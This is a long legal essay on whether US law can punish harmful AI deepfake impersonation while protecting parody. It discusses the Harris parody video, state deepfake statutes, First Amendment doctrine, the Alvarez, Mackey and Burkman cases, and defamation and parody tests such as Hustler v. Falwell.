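# Can US law separate harmful synthetic impersonation from protected parody and expression?

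## What synthetic impersonation is and what the First Amendment protects

Synthetic impersonation is the use of artificial intelligence to make or alter audio, images, video or conversation so that a real person appears to say or do something they never said or did. A deepfake is a realistic synthetic recording of a real person, whatever its purpose. Fraudsters use deepfakes to ask for money in a relative's voice, and abusers make sexual images of people who never posed for any. Advertisers, campaign consultants and comedians use the same software. US law has long punished fraud and protected parody, which imitates its target to comment on it, and satire, which ridicules people or conduct with or without imitation. Since 2019, when California and Texas enacted their first laws on election deepfakes, state legislators have tried to write statutes that restrict the harmful uses without restricting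 the others. Their main obstacle is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech.

### The Harris video

On July 25, 2024, Kamala Harris, then vice president, released the first advertisement of her presidential campaign. The next day Christopher Kohls, a conservative YouTuber known as Mr. Reagan, posted a doctored version on YouTube and X and labelled it a parody. He kept many of the campaign's clips and its "Harris for President" branding, but replaced her narration with an AI clone of her voice. In the new narration, Harris calls herself a "diversity hire" and credits Joe Biden with teaching her to "carefully hide your total incompetence", according to a fact check by the television station ABC10. YouTube showed a notice that the sound or visuals were synthetic or heavily edited. The video itself contained no disclaimer about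 AI, as the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk faces off with Gavin Newsom* pointed out.

Most people saw the video through Elon Musk, the owner of X, who shared it the same day with the caption "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji but did not mention that it was a parody. His post drew 130 million views, far more than Kohls's own, according to ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*. On July 28 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, responded on X that "manipulating a voice in an 'ad' like this one should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks. Musk answered that "parody is legal in America", Government Technology reported, and by that evening he had pinned Kohls's original post to his profile and explained that the video was satire.

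Kohls maintained that the video was obviously a joke, with or without a label. The Associated Press consulted two people, who disagreed with each other about this. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, thought most people would not believe the voice was Harris's, though he added that her voice made the words more powerful. Rob Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was certain that most people would take the video for real. These were impressions rather than measurements. Kohls and Musk also posted the same file with different captions, so their viewers could reasonably have reached different conclusions about it.

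### What the states have enacted

Newsom signed his bill that September. By July 30, 2026, 49 states had passed at least one deepfake law, according to a count by the political encyclopedia Ballotpedia (Ryan, 2026, *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*). Legislatures enacted 87 percent of these laws in 2024 or later.

States have come closest to agreement on sexual deepfakes. Forty-eight states have laws on them, all but Ohio and New Mexico, according to Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). Thirty-six of those states cover both child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults. New Mexico does have a law on election deepfakes, so Ohio is the only state with no deepfake law.

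The July count lists 33 states with election deepfake laws. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, last updated on October 21, 2026, also lists 33. Both include Massachusetts, whose law expired in February 2025, and Hawaii, whose law a court struck down. Excluding those two leaves 31, matching the National Conference of State Legislatures' June 2026 figure. Even 31 overstates what states can enforce. A federal judge struck down one of California's laws in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a ruling the state has appealed, and MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reported a similar ruling against Montana's law in September.

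Most of these laws let a fabricated recording circulate if it carries a warning. According to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026), the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 28 states with such laws and three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, that prohibit certain election deepfakes even with a warning. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* adds Oregon to the three. Coverage also has gaps. Louisiana's 2026 law on campaign advertisements, for example, excludes candidates for federal office. By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified at least 164 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI, with nearly $80 million spent on them. About seven in ten did not disclose that they used AI, but that figure includes uses other than impersonation, and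 nobody has established how many of the advertisements broke a law.

Likeness laws are harder to count because every state already recognises some right of publicity, which lets people control certain uses, mainly commercial, of their name, voice or likeness. In August 2026 the legal blog Byte Back (2026) listed eight states with statutes written specifically for AI-made replicas: Tennessee, California, Illinois, New York, Utah, Arkansas, Montana and Washington. Eight is probably a minimum, since WashU Law's *Intellectual Property* tracker also mentions Maine.

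### How courts judge a law that restricts speech

The First Amendment restricts federal, state and local government but not private companies, so YouTube or X may remove a parody that no legislature could ban. As the free-speech group FIRE points out in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, speech does not lose the amendment's protection just because it was made with AI, and conduct that was already illegal stays illegal when AI is used.

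A court usually starts by asking whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A limit on loudspeaker volume is content-neutral because it covers campaign speeches and pop songs alike. A ban on fabricated recordings of candidates is content-based because an official has to examine what a recording depicts to know whether the ban applies. Judges are most suspicious of content-based laws that also favour one side of an argument, which lawyers call viewpoint-based. A statute that penalised deepfakes that hurt a candidate, but not those that flatter one, would be open to challenge as viewpoint-based. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech* (2023) explains that these distinctions reflect a worry that government could use such laws to push particular ideas out of public debate.

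The court must also decide whether the speech belongs to an unprotected category, meaning one of the historically defined kinds of speech that government may punish for their content. Fraud, defamation and speech integral to criminal conduct matter most for impersonation. Other categories include true threats, obscenity and child sexual abuse material. The Supreme Court settled in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that falsity alone does not make speech unprotected, and it has never recognised a category for realistic fake pictures of people. A state that wants to punish a deepfake can therefore try to show that the particular recording falls into an existing category, such as fraud. If it cannot, it must defend the law as a restriction on protected speech.

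The Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* notes that a law restricting protected speech may be upheld, and that a law limited to unprotected speech may still be open to challenge. For example, the government may punish defamation, but it may not single out defamation that criticises the government.

Most content-based restrictions on protected speech face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the restriction serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Few judges doubt that honest elections are a compelling interest, so the dispute is usually about the means. If a defamation lawsuit, a fraud prosecution or a prompt public correction would deal with the problem about as well, a broader ban fails. Content-neutral laws and many rules on commercial advertising face intermediate scrutiny, a more forgiving test.

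A law can also be challenged as vague or overbroad. It is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it against whomever they please. If a city banned "unfair" images of public officials, for instance, a cartoonist could not tell which caricatures were illegal. Even a clear law is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with the speech that government may punish. For example, North Dakota's House Bill 1320, which failed, would have made it a misdemeanour to produce, possess or share a deceptive deepfake without the consent of the person in it, even if no one was harmed. FIRE objected that such a ban would reach political commentary and parody, citing a viral fake of Mark Zuckerberg talking about his control of user data and a TikTok account that satirises Tom Cruise.

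### Facial challenges, as-applied challenges and standing

A speaker can challenge an entire law or only its use against them. In an as-applied challenge, the speaker argues that the government may not punish this particular speech, and a win leaves the law in force for other people. In a facial challenge, the speaker argues that the law is invalid in general. Outside free speech cases, this is very hard to establish because the challenger normally has to show that the law has no valid applications. The Supreme Court has relaxed that rule for speech. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a court first works out everything the law covers, then decides which applications are unconstitutional, and strikes the law down if those substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*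 (2024) applied this test to the law that followed the Harris video.

The choice matters for deepfake laws because one statute may cover both a cruel hoax and a harmless joke, and a successful facial challenge stops the state from using that statute to punish either.

Speakers also need standing, meaning they must have suffered or be facing an injury that a court can remedy. They do not have to wait for a prosecution. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a dispute over Ohio's ban on false campaign statements, the Supreme Court allowed suits by people who intend to say something the law arguably forbids and who face a credible threat of enforcement. Without that rule, many people would keep quiet and nobody would test the law. Kohls sued California the day Newsom signed the bill, and the state did not dispute his standing. A plaintiff who sues this early can also request a preliminary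 injunction, which suspends enforcement while the case continues, but must show, among other things, that they are likely to win.

The maker of a deepfake may also raise the First Amendment as a defence when the victim sues. The court then has an actual recording to examine, along with evidence of who saw it and how it affected them.

### The ladder of mental states

Impersonation laws also differ in what the defendant must have intended, known or failed to notice. Lawyers call this element *mens rea* or scienter. The states of mind are ranked, with the hardest to prove at the top. In the examples below, a man shares a fake recording in which a surgeon admits operating while drunk.

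| Mental state | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wants to bring about the result | He shares the recording because he wants her patients to leave her |
| Knowledge | The person is aware of the facts, or practically certain of the result | He knows that it is fake and that she will lose patients, but he only wants the clicks |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial risk | A friend warns him that it is probably fake, and he shares it without checking |
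| Negligence | The person misses a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | He believes it, although the account that posted it is full of obvious fakes |
| Strict liability | No mental state is necessary | He checks carefully, believes it with good reason, and is liable anyway |

In everyday legal usage, "intent" usually means purpose and sometimes also knowledge, so the word alone does not show which mental state a law requires. According to MultiState, the standards in state election laws range from intent to deceive down to "knew or should have known". "Should have known" is a negligence standard. FIRE criticised a Vermont bill that included it, arguing that a person who merely reposted a viral meme of a candidate could end up in court.

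A single law can also require different mental states for different elements. Maryland's 2026 law, as the Kansas Press Association describes it, requires that a person create, use or spread the deepfake knowingly or recklessly, and also have an aim such as influencing how someone votes. A Utah proposal, as state senator Balderree (2026) outlines it in *Prohibiting AI Election Interference*, instead makes the intention to injure a candidate or influence the result part of the definition of a forbidden deepfake, while the person who distributes it need only act knowingly or with reckless disregard. Under that wording, someone with no political aim might be liable for passing on a recording that someone else made with a political aim.

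### Six test cases

Six invented cases, lettered A to F, illustrate how these rules apply. All involve the same fictional mayor of an American city, who is running for re-election and has not consented to any of them.

- **A, the robocall.** Shortly before the vote, residents receive an automated phone call in a clone of the mayor's voice. It gives them the wrong date for the election.
- **B, the song.** Someone posts a song in which her cloned voice promises to replace the city's buses with ostriches. The post has no label.
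- **C, the confession.** A realistic video shows her admitting that she took a bribe from a property developer. Its maker posts it with the caption "parody". A second person then reposts the video without the caption.
- **D, the mattresses.** A shop runs an advertisement in which her cloned voice recommends its mattresses.
- **E, the sexual image.** Someone publishes a realistic sexual image of her with the word "fake" across it.
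- **F, the chatbot.** A political group sets up a chatbot that messages voters as the mayor, answers their questions in her manner and asks for their votes.

The descriptions leave open what each maker knew or wanted, so any case could sit on any rung of the ladder. The potential injuries also differ. In A the falsehood is about the calendar and voters are most directly at risk, while in D the mayor may object to the use of her voice even if every word about the mattresses is true. In C, as with the Harris video, the content is posted first with a label and then without one. In E the label is accurate, but a viewer who reads and believes it still sees the image. In F there is no fixed recording because the chatbot composes new sentences for each voter, which the group behind it may never have read.

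## When the law may punish a lie

A deepfake that viewers believe is real is a form of lie, so any law punishing it must follow the constitutional rules on lying. Most of those rules come from *United States v. Alvarez*, the 2012 case that denied the government a general power to punish falsehood, but the justices could not agree on a test for laws against lying.

### Three opinions about a medal

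Xavier Alvarez falsely claimed at a public meeting that he had received the Congressional Medal of Honor, the highest US military decoration. The Stolen Valor Act made this a federal crime punishable by up to a year in prison, according to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis*. Six justices voted to strike down the Act and three to uphold it. Only four of the six agreed on the reasons, so their opinion is a plurality.

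Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for those four, refused to add false statements to the unprotected categories and applied strict scrutiny. According to the federal judiciary's own summary, U.S. Courts' *Holding*, he objected that the Act covered a lie told at any time, in any place and to any person, whether or not the liar hoped to profit. He reasoned that if the Court upheld it, the government could draw up an endless list of subjects on which lying was a crime. He also found that the government had not shown that it needed the Act. It had no evidence that impostors lowered the public's opinion of military medals, and it could have published an online database of the real recipients.

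Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, also found the Act invalid, but he applied intermediate scrutiny. He weighed the harm to speech against the importance of the law's aims, how far the law would achieve them, and whether a less restrictive law could achieve them too. The Act failed this test because it reached family and social conversations, where such lies seldom hurt anyone. A narrower law might therefore survive. Congress passed one in 2013 that, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Alvarez*, applies to fraudulent claims made to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

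Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, would have given lies about medals no protection. Even he thought it "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth" about history, religion, science and other public matters.

When no opinion has a majority, lower courts normally follow the one that supports the result on the narrowest ground. The law professor Eugene Volokh (2022), in *When Are Lies Constitutionally Protected?*, treats Breyer's concurrence as the controlling opinion. If he is right, some laws against lying face only intermediate scrutiny, and legislatures have more room to punish lies. The US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states, holds instead that neither opinion binds lower courts on its own because neither is a "logical subset" of the other. It also holds that laws on false political speech face strict scrutiny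 whichever opinion controls. In that court, at least, the disagreement matters less for election deepfakes than for fake recordings on nonpolitical subjects.

### What punishable lies have in common

No justice doubted that fraud and perjury would remain crimes. Kennedy distinguished them from Alvarez's boast because they involve a "legally cognizable harm", an injury that the law recognises apart from the false belief itself.

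Fraud is the easiest example. A swindler gains money by lying to an identifiable victim, who relies on the lie, meaning that they act on it and are harmed by doing so. These features outweigh the protection the speech would otherwise have. Asking for charitable donations is protected speech, for instance, but in *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003) the Supreme Court allowed a fraud case against fundraisers who had misled donors into giving millions.

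Perjury lacks some of these features. A witness who lies under oath to protect a friend may gain nothing, and she has committed perjury even if no juror believes her. The law punishes her because courts cannot work if witnesses may lie to them. Impersonating a government officer is similar. A man who poses as a police officer and orders a driver out of her car may not want her money, but he is exploiting people's obedience to real officers. If many people did this, drivers would stop obeying the police.

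So material gain cannot be the test, even though Kennedy criticised the Stolen Valor Act for ignoring it. Tushnet (2012), in *U.S. v. Alvarez*, a commentary written just after the ruling, also pointed out that people publish much fully protected speech for material gain. Newspapers and novels are examples. Reliance is not essential either, since perjury does not require the jury to be deceived. Fraud, perjury and impersonating an officer each involve a specific injury, or a serious risk of one, to a particular person or to an official process. Defamation also fits, since it damages a particular person's reputation.

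The same reasoning applies when the liar uses AI. Someone who uses a cloned voice to ask a grandmother for bail money is committing ordinary fraud. A fake recording that misleads viewers about a senator's opinion of farm subsidies is harder to punish, because it is difficult to identify anyone it has injured in a way the law already recognises.

### Lies about voting and lies about politics

Injury does not explain every case, however. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that government may not punish even deliberate lies about itself, although such lies can do great damage. Volokh explains the pattern by who is best placed to establish the truth. When someone lies about history, science or the government, scholars, journalists and officials have the means and motive to reply. Their conclusions are also more credible if everyone is free to challenge them. When a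 witness lies about who started a fight in a car park, hardly anyone outside the courtroom will investigate, so the legal system has to establish what happened.

He thinks lies about candidates mostly belong in the first group, because a candidate's opponents will usually expose them. He is tentatively inclined to agree with the courts that have struck down general bans on campaign lies. The highest court of Massachusetts struck one down in *Commonwealth v. Lucas* (2015), worrying that someone could file a bogus complaint just before an election and tie up a rival's campaign. Federal appeals courts have reached similar conclusions in cases from Minnesota, Ohio and North Carolina.

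Volokh thinks the government has a better case for punishing lies about the "when, where, how, and who of elections". A judge can check when the polls close without taking a political side. Many of these lies also appear too late for officials and journalists to correct them. *VP Candidate Tim Walz on "There's No Guarantee to Free Speech"*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the blog he founded, cites a count of thirteen states that prohibit false statements about voting requirements or procedures. The Supreme Court said in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that it did not doubt states could prohibit messages intended to mislead voters on these subjects. But that case was about political clothing inside polling places, so the remark was an aside that does not bind other courts.

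Some scholars would let government go further. Shanor (2025) argues that fighting election lies advances the most fundamental values of the First Amendment. Recently, however, courts have mostly ruled against laws that punish campaign lies.

Volokh admits that his line is blurred. The advertisement in *Sullivan* contained a claim that police had arrested Martin Luther King Jr. seven times, which was as easy to check as a polling hour, yet the Court would not let the government punish it as a libel on the government. Lower courts, however, have generally let states punish lies to voters about who wrote or endorsed campaign material, and a candidate's cloned voice is often such a lie. Many of those rulings came before *Alvarez*, and Volokh asks whether it has undermined them.

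### Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison

In August 2026 the Eighth Circuit ruled on speech about who may vote. Minnesota allows people with felony convictions to vote unless they are in prison. The Minnesota Voters Alliance, an election-integrity group, believes the state constitution bars them from voting until they have finished their sentence, including any supervised release, and it wants to keep saying so publicly.

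In the 60 days before an election, a Minnesota statute forbids people to transmit information they know to be materially false if they intend to impede or prevent someone from voting. The ban expressly includes information about voter eligibility and the time, place or manner of an election. Violations are a gross misdemeanour. Officials, and anyone injured by a violation, can also sue for damages or for an order that stops the speech in advance.

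The Alliance sued to block the law, and Anoka County counterclaimed, alleging that the group had already broken it. According to the Minnesota Attorney General, the trial judge rejected the Alliance's case because people who believe what they say cannot be knowingly lying. The Alliance had first announced that felons still serving their sentences had no right to vote. During the case, it added that this was because the state constitution overrode the statute. The Anoka County Attorney's *Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2023) argued that the addition only made a false statement look scholarly. The new version could at least as easily be read as a legal opinion, which a court might one day adopt.

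The three appeals judges sided with the Alliance. Judge Stras (2026), in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, wrote that each side based its opinion on an objective fact, one on the constitution and the other on a statute, and that the government could not endorse one view and criminalise the other. He read the aside in *Mansky* to mean only that states may ban misleading messages when the ban is otherwise consistent with the First Amendment. The state argued that the speech was unprotected because it kept people from voting. Stras replied that fraud requires someone to rely on the lie, but this statute required only knowledge and intent. He added that no historical category of unprotected speech covers false statements about voting.

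The statute therefore faced strict scrutiny, and it failed for several reasons. Minnesota has contact details for every felon under supervision and could have called or emailed them about their rights. Because anyone injured could sue, political opponents could use the law to harass the group. The law also left out lies that encourage ineligible people to vote, so an advertisement could falsely say that 16-year-olds may vote but could not say that felons may not. Separately, Stras objected to the power to block speech in advance on only a "reasonable basis" for expecting a violation.

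The ruling protects only the Alliance and its members. The judges rejected the claim that the statute is vague, did not decide whether the ban on false information is overbroad, and left the provisions on intimidation and interference to the trial court. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the decision concerns a sincere dispute about constitutional law and does not apply to someone who lies about a date.

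But the reasoning is broader than that. If voting lies are protected unless someone relies on them, strict scrutiny applies even to a cynical lie about polling hours. This is the weakest part of the opinion. Volokh lists "fraudulent attempts to get money" among the lies that the Supreme Court has left unprotected, and perjury is an even closer comparison because it threatens an official process, as voting lies do. But perjury has centuries of legal history behind it. Stras quoted the Supreme Court's observation in 1900 that the American system of elections was unknown to the common law, so a state would struggle to find a comparable tradition for lies about voting.

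### The text-to-vote memes

Douglass Mackey's case seemed likely to settle whether the government may punish lies about how to vote. Mackey had about 51,000 Twitter followers under the name Ricky Vaughn. In the week before the 2016 presidential election, he posted two images, one in Spanish, that invited Hillary Clinton's supporters to vote by texting "Hillary" to 59925. He also reposted a similar image. Jurecic (2024) reported for the legal site Lawfare that his first post imitated a Clinton campaign advertisement and used the campaign's logo. Mackey testified that he wanted to annoy the campaign and the media, and that anyone would know you cannot vote from home.

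A jury convicted him in 2023 under Section 241, a federal law against conspiring to injure people in the exercise of their constitutional rights, and the judge sentenced him to seven months in prison. In July 2025 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the conviction and ordered an acquittal because prosecutors had not produced enough evidence that he knowingly joined a conspiracy (*United States v. Mackey*, 2025). Section 241 applies only when two or more people agree on the unlawful aim, so posting the images without such an agreement, even to stop people voting, would not violate it.

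Prosecutors said Mackey had joined a scheme planned in a private Twitter group called the War Room. He belonged to the group, but he had posted nothing there in the preceding two weeks and had downloaded his two images from the public message board 4chan. The War Room received more than 600 messages a day. Only twelve of them concerned the scheme, and prosecutors could not show that he had seen any of those.

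The judges did not rule on the First Amendment, and they assumed without deciding that Section 241 covers this kind of deception. The decision was therefore neither a victory for free speech, as some of Mackey's supporters call it, nor a ruling that legalised lying about elections, as some critics think. The record shows how hard it can be to prove injury. About 5,000 people texted the number, but roughly 98 percent received an automatic reply that the advertisement had nothing to do with the campaign, and prosecutors presented no evidence that Mackey's posts had tricked anyone out of voting.

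### Recordings that pose as evidence

Perhaps realistic fake recordings deserve stricter rules than other lies because people treat recordings as evidence. Listeners can ask a man who claims that a senator took a bribe how he knows, but if he plays them a fake video of her confessing, they may feel that they have seen the proof. Her denial will not help much, because a guilty senator would deny it too.

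Volokh also argues that people who claim to have seen something themselves are especially likely to be believed and especially hard to rebut. He would let the government punish such lies even on politically sensitive subjects, if they also amount to fraud, perjury or another punishable kind of lie. A convincing deepfake can be more persuasive than a lying witness, because viewers think they have seen the event themselves. Mixing it with genuine material makes it more persuasive still. Stewart and Littau report in *The Right to Lie with AI?* that in 2023 Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign published real photographs mixed with apparently AI-made images of Donald Trump hugging and kissing the health official Anthony Fauci.

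Forgers did all this long before AI. Weeks before the 1880 presidential election, a newspaper printed a forged letter in which the candidate James Garfield appeared to favour Chinese immigration. In 1950, opponents of Senator Millard Tydings distributed a composite photograph that seemed to show him with Earl Browder, a former leader of the American Communist Party. Both fakes looked like evidence, but neither led the courts to create a new category of unprotected speech.

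The reply is right that the deception is old, but it is less convincing on how much has changed. Voices and moving pictures used to be very hard to fake, which is partly why people trusted them. Still, the history of forgery does not support a general ban on deepfakes. Forgery was traditionally the crime of making a false document, such as a will or a cheque, in order to defraud. That supports punishing the use of a cloned voice to steal, but not every false recording of a politician. The Supreme Court has also refused to create new unprotected categories of speech for depictions of animal cruelty and for violent video games, because there was no long tradition of banning them.

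The argument is more useful to a state already defending its law under strict scrutiny. Courts often strike down bans on lies because a public correction would work as well. A state might answer with evidence that viewers still believe a fake recording after hearing the correction, or that the correction reaches too few of them before they vote. The evidence would have to concern the kind of recording the law covers. Stewart and Littau doubt that most state laws can overcome the First Amendment's protection of false political speech, and they would prefer that AI companies add watermarks and online services add labels.

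### Deciding case A: the wrong election date

In case A, residents receive an automated call shortly before an election. The mayor's cloned voice gives them the wrong date for the vote. A state should be able to punish the caller if it proves that he knew the date was wrong and meant to stop people from voting. Any judge can look up the date, and misstating it contributes nothing to political debate. Residents who believe the call lose their vote, which is a more definite injury than a poor opinion of a candidate.

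The nearest precedent is the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *People v Burkman* (2024). In 2020 Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl arranged robocalls to Black neighbourhoods in and around Detroit, falsely warning that if people voted by mail, police would use their details to pursue old warrants and credit card companies would use them to collect debts. The court held that the call was neither a true threat nor speech integral to criminal conduct, so it had constitutional protection. The court did not strike down the state's election law, but ruled that, when applied to otherwise protected speech, it covers only intentional falsehoods about voting requirements or procedures that are meant to deter voters or influence their votes. The majority criticised the dissenting justices' reading of the law because it would let off someone whose robocalls falsely said that the polls would stay open three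 hours later, an example very close to case A.

A lower court then upheld the charges. Judge Redford (2024) dissented because the robocall concerned the consequences of voting, not the procedure. That objection would not apply to a false election date. Burkman and Wohl eventually pleaded no contest and received a year's probation, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Sentenced for Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025).

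The Eighth Circuit's decision makes the outcome less certain in Minnesota. Some of the court's objections, such as the one about lies that encourage ineligible people to vote, would apply to the same statute even if the lie were about a date. But a public correction, the court's main alternative to punishment, would be less effective in case A, where deceived residents need only stay at home and the election office may not know who received the call. Minnesota knew which felons to contact, and everyone who fell for Mackey's trick had to text a number that could send a warning back. A law would have a better chance of being upheld if it covered only knowing lies about when, where and how to vote, and only public prosecutors could enforce it.

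Prosecutors also need a law that covers the conduct. Section 241 would not apply to a caller who acted alone, and most states do not specifically prohibit lies about voting procedure, although a general election-fraud law like Michigan's may be enough. Prosecutors can sometimes bring other charges. The ACLU of Michigan noted that Burkman and Wohl pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud in Ohio over a similar scheme, and that federal regulators fined them $5.1 million for their robocalls.

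The caller would be just as guilty if he had read out the false date in his own voice, so the state does not need a deepfake law to prosecute him. Cloning the mayor's voice makes the message more believable and helps to prove that the caller meant to deceive people about who was calling. Prosecutors would still have to show that he knew the date was wrong.

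## Defamation and the test for parody

When a fake recording damages someone's reputation, that person can sue for defamation without needing a deepfake law. Defamation covers written falsehoods (libel) and spoken ones (slander). Politicians and celebrities have often sued over jokes, and US courts have used those cases to work out how to tell a parody from a lie.

### What the plaintiff has to prove

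Defamation law varies by state, but the plaintiff must generally show that the defendant communicated to someone else a false statement of fact about an identifiable person and harmed that person's reputation. The plaintiff must also prove some degree of fault.

A deepfake that its maker never shows to anyone does not defame its subject. The plaintiff is usually easy to identify, because a deepfake reproduces their face or voice. A plaintiff can also be identifiable without being named. In *Pring v. Penthouse* (1982), the magazine had written about a Miss Wyoming called Charlene, and the jury found that readers would take her to be the real Miss Wyoming, Kimerli Pring.

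Defamation also requires harm to reputation, which rules out many more recordings. Stewart and Littau describe how the radio host Mark Kaye made an AI image of Donald Trump with his arms around a group of Black women at a party and shared it with more than a million Facebook followers. The image may have misled voters, but it flattered Trump, so he would have had no claim. In Georgia, a legislator who wanted to ban election deepfakes used AI copies of two opponents' voices to make them appear to endorse his bill. Both had reason to be annoyed, but appearing to support an election bill would hardly damage their reputations. Voters who were deceived cannot sue for defamation, because the law compensates only the person depicted.

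### How a recording can be a false statement

People treat recordings as evidence, so the maker of a deepfake who posts a realistic video implies that the event happened, even if he adds no caption. This implication counts against him if he argues that he stated nothing because he only posted a video.

The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about invented quotations in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). Readers usually take quotation marks to mean that a person spoke those words. The Court said a made-up quotation can injure someone in two ways. It may contain a damaging falsehood, as when an official appears to admit to a crime he did not commit. It may also reflect badly on the supposed speaker, whatever its subject. A fake recording of a teacher mocking her pupils would injure her in the second way, even if it contained no factual claim.

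*Masson* also limits the argument. The Court held that changing a speaker's words makes a quotation false in libel law only if it materially changes the meaning. If a mayor admitted in a letter that she took a bribe, and someone had a clone of her voice read it aloud, she would probably lose a defamation case because the damaging part of the recording would be true.

Plaintiffs have begun to apply this reasoning to AI images. The complaint in *Doe v. xAI*, filed in January 2026, alleges that the images falsely suggested that people "were actually photographed" in a revealing or sexualised way, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. People who spread a deepfake can also be sued. The rapper Megan Thee Stallion sued the blogger Milagro Gramz for promoting and circulating a pornographic deepfake of her, alleging emotional distress, lost income and damage to her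 reputation, according to the OECD's *Megan Thee Stallion Sues Blogger Over AI Deepfake Porn and Defamation* (2025).

### Fault and the survival of *Sullivan*

The level of fault required depends on who is suing. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan*, public officials must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court later extended the rule to other public figures, such as celebrities. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), it let states set a lower standard for private people, as long as they do not impose strict liability. Most states chose negligence. A private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury but, at least when the subject is of public concern, cannot get punitive damages.

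Large libel awards against major newspapers are possible but rare. In August 2026 Kai Spears, a former college basketball player, won $9.25 million from the New York Times, which had wrongly placed him at the scene of a fatal shooting. About $7.5 million of that was punitive damages. The verdict was the paper's first libel defeat in more than 60 years. In *Times v. Sullivan*, a collection of his blog posts, the journalist Dan Kennedy uses the verdict to explain why the distinction between public and private figures matters. He expected an appeal.

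*Sullivan* has critics on the Supreme Court, but it was still the law in late 2026. In June the Court refused to hear the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's suit against CNN, in which he asked it to overrule the decision. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc* (2026). He argued that the actual malice rule has no basis in the Constitution's text or history, and that the founding generation thought public figures had, if anything, stronger defamation claims than other people. The Court needs four votes to hear a case, and Quinn's *Supreme Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN* reports that no other justice has shown interest in reconsidering the rule.

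On October 5 the Court also declined to restore an $8.2 million verdict that former Senate candidate Roy Moore had won over a campaign advertisement (PBS News, *Supreme Court rejects Roy Moore's push to restore $8.2 million defamation verdict*, 2026). Refusing to hear a case sets no precedent, so the refusal leaves *Sullivan* in force without reaffirming it.

Lower courts continue to apply the actual malice standard. Just before the November 2026 election, a federal judge dismissed President Trump's lawsuit against the Wall Street Journal over its report that he had sent Jeffrey Epstein a birthday letter, which Trump called "a fake thing". The judge held that Trump's denial did not require the paper to abandon its investigation, according to the Free Speech Center's *Amidst election noise, some good news for the First Amendment* (2026). Trump has appealed. The same reasoning should protect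 a newspaper that investigates a leaked recording, believes it is real and publishes it over the subject's denial, even if the recording later proves to be a deepfake.

The person who made the deepfake, by contrast, knows that the event never happened. If actual malice means only knowing that the words or pictures are literally false, the requirement protects reporters who make honest mistakes but not satirists, who invent things deliberately and so need some other protection.

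### Jerry Falwell's first time

The test for parody comes mainly from *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Campari, the liqueur company, had run advertisements in which celebrities talked suggestively about their "first time", meaning the first time they drank Campari. Hustler copied the format for a fake interview in which Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister, describes a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom said "ad parody -- not to be taken seriously", and the table of contents listed the page as fiction.

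Falwell sued for libel and for intentional infliction of emotional distress, a claim for outrageous conduct that causes severe suffering. The jury rejected the libel claim because nobody could reasonably understand the parody as describing actual facts about him. It still awarded him $100,000 for his distress, plus $50,000 in punitive damages from each of two defendants.

The US Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that a public figure cannot recover for distress caused by such a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Falwell had argued that Hustler meant to hurt him and that the parody was too outrageous to deserve protection. Chief Justice William Rehnquist answered that political cartoonists often mean to hurt their targets, and that jurors asked to punish "outrageousness" would end up punishing whatever they disliked. He doubted that any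 principled standard could distinguish Hustler's page from a respectable cartoon.

The decision stops public figures from avoiding the limits on defamation claims by suing for emotional distress instead. It gives less guidance on how to recognise a parody. The jury had found that the page was not believable, which was easy to decide, and the justices accepted that finding without examining the question themselves.

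Two years later, in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal*, the Court confirmed that the Constitution protects statements that people cannot reasonably interpret as stating actual facts about someone. A newspaper column had implied that a high school wrestling coach lied under oath. The Court let the coach's case proceed because a court could check whether he had lied. It added that a writer cannot escape liability for an accusation by putting "in my opinion" in front of it. So the wording of a disclaimer matters less than what the audience would understand from the whole publication.

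### The clues that courts look for

Most courts use a test for parody that comes from *Pring*, a case that predates *Hustler*. Penthouse had published a story in which a fictional Miss Wyoming performed sexual acts during the talent portion of the Miss America pageant. The jury found for Pring, but the federal appeals court threw out the verdict. It said that calling a story fiction or humour does not decide whether it is defamatory. A court must ask whether people could reasonably understand the passages, in context, as describing actual facts or events. The court found that readers could not have understood this story that way, because the events it described were physically impossible.

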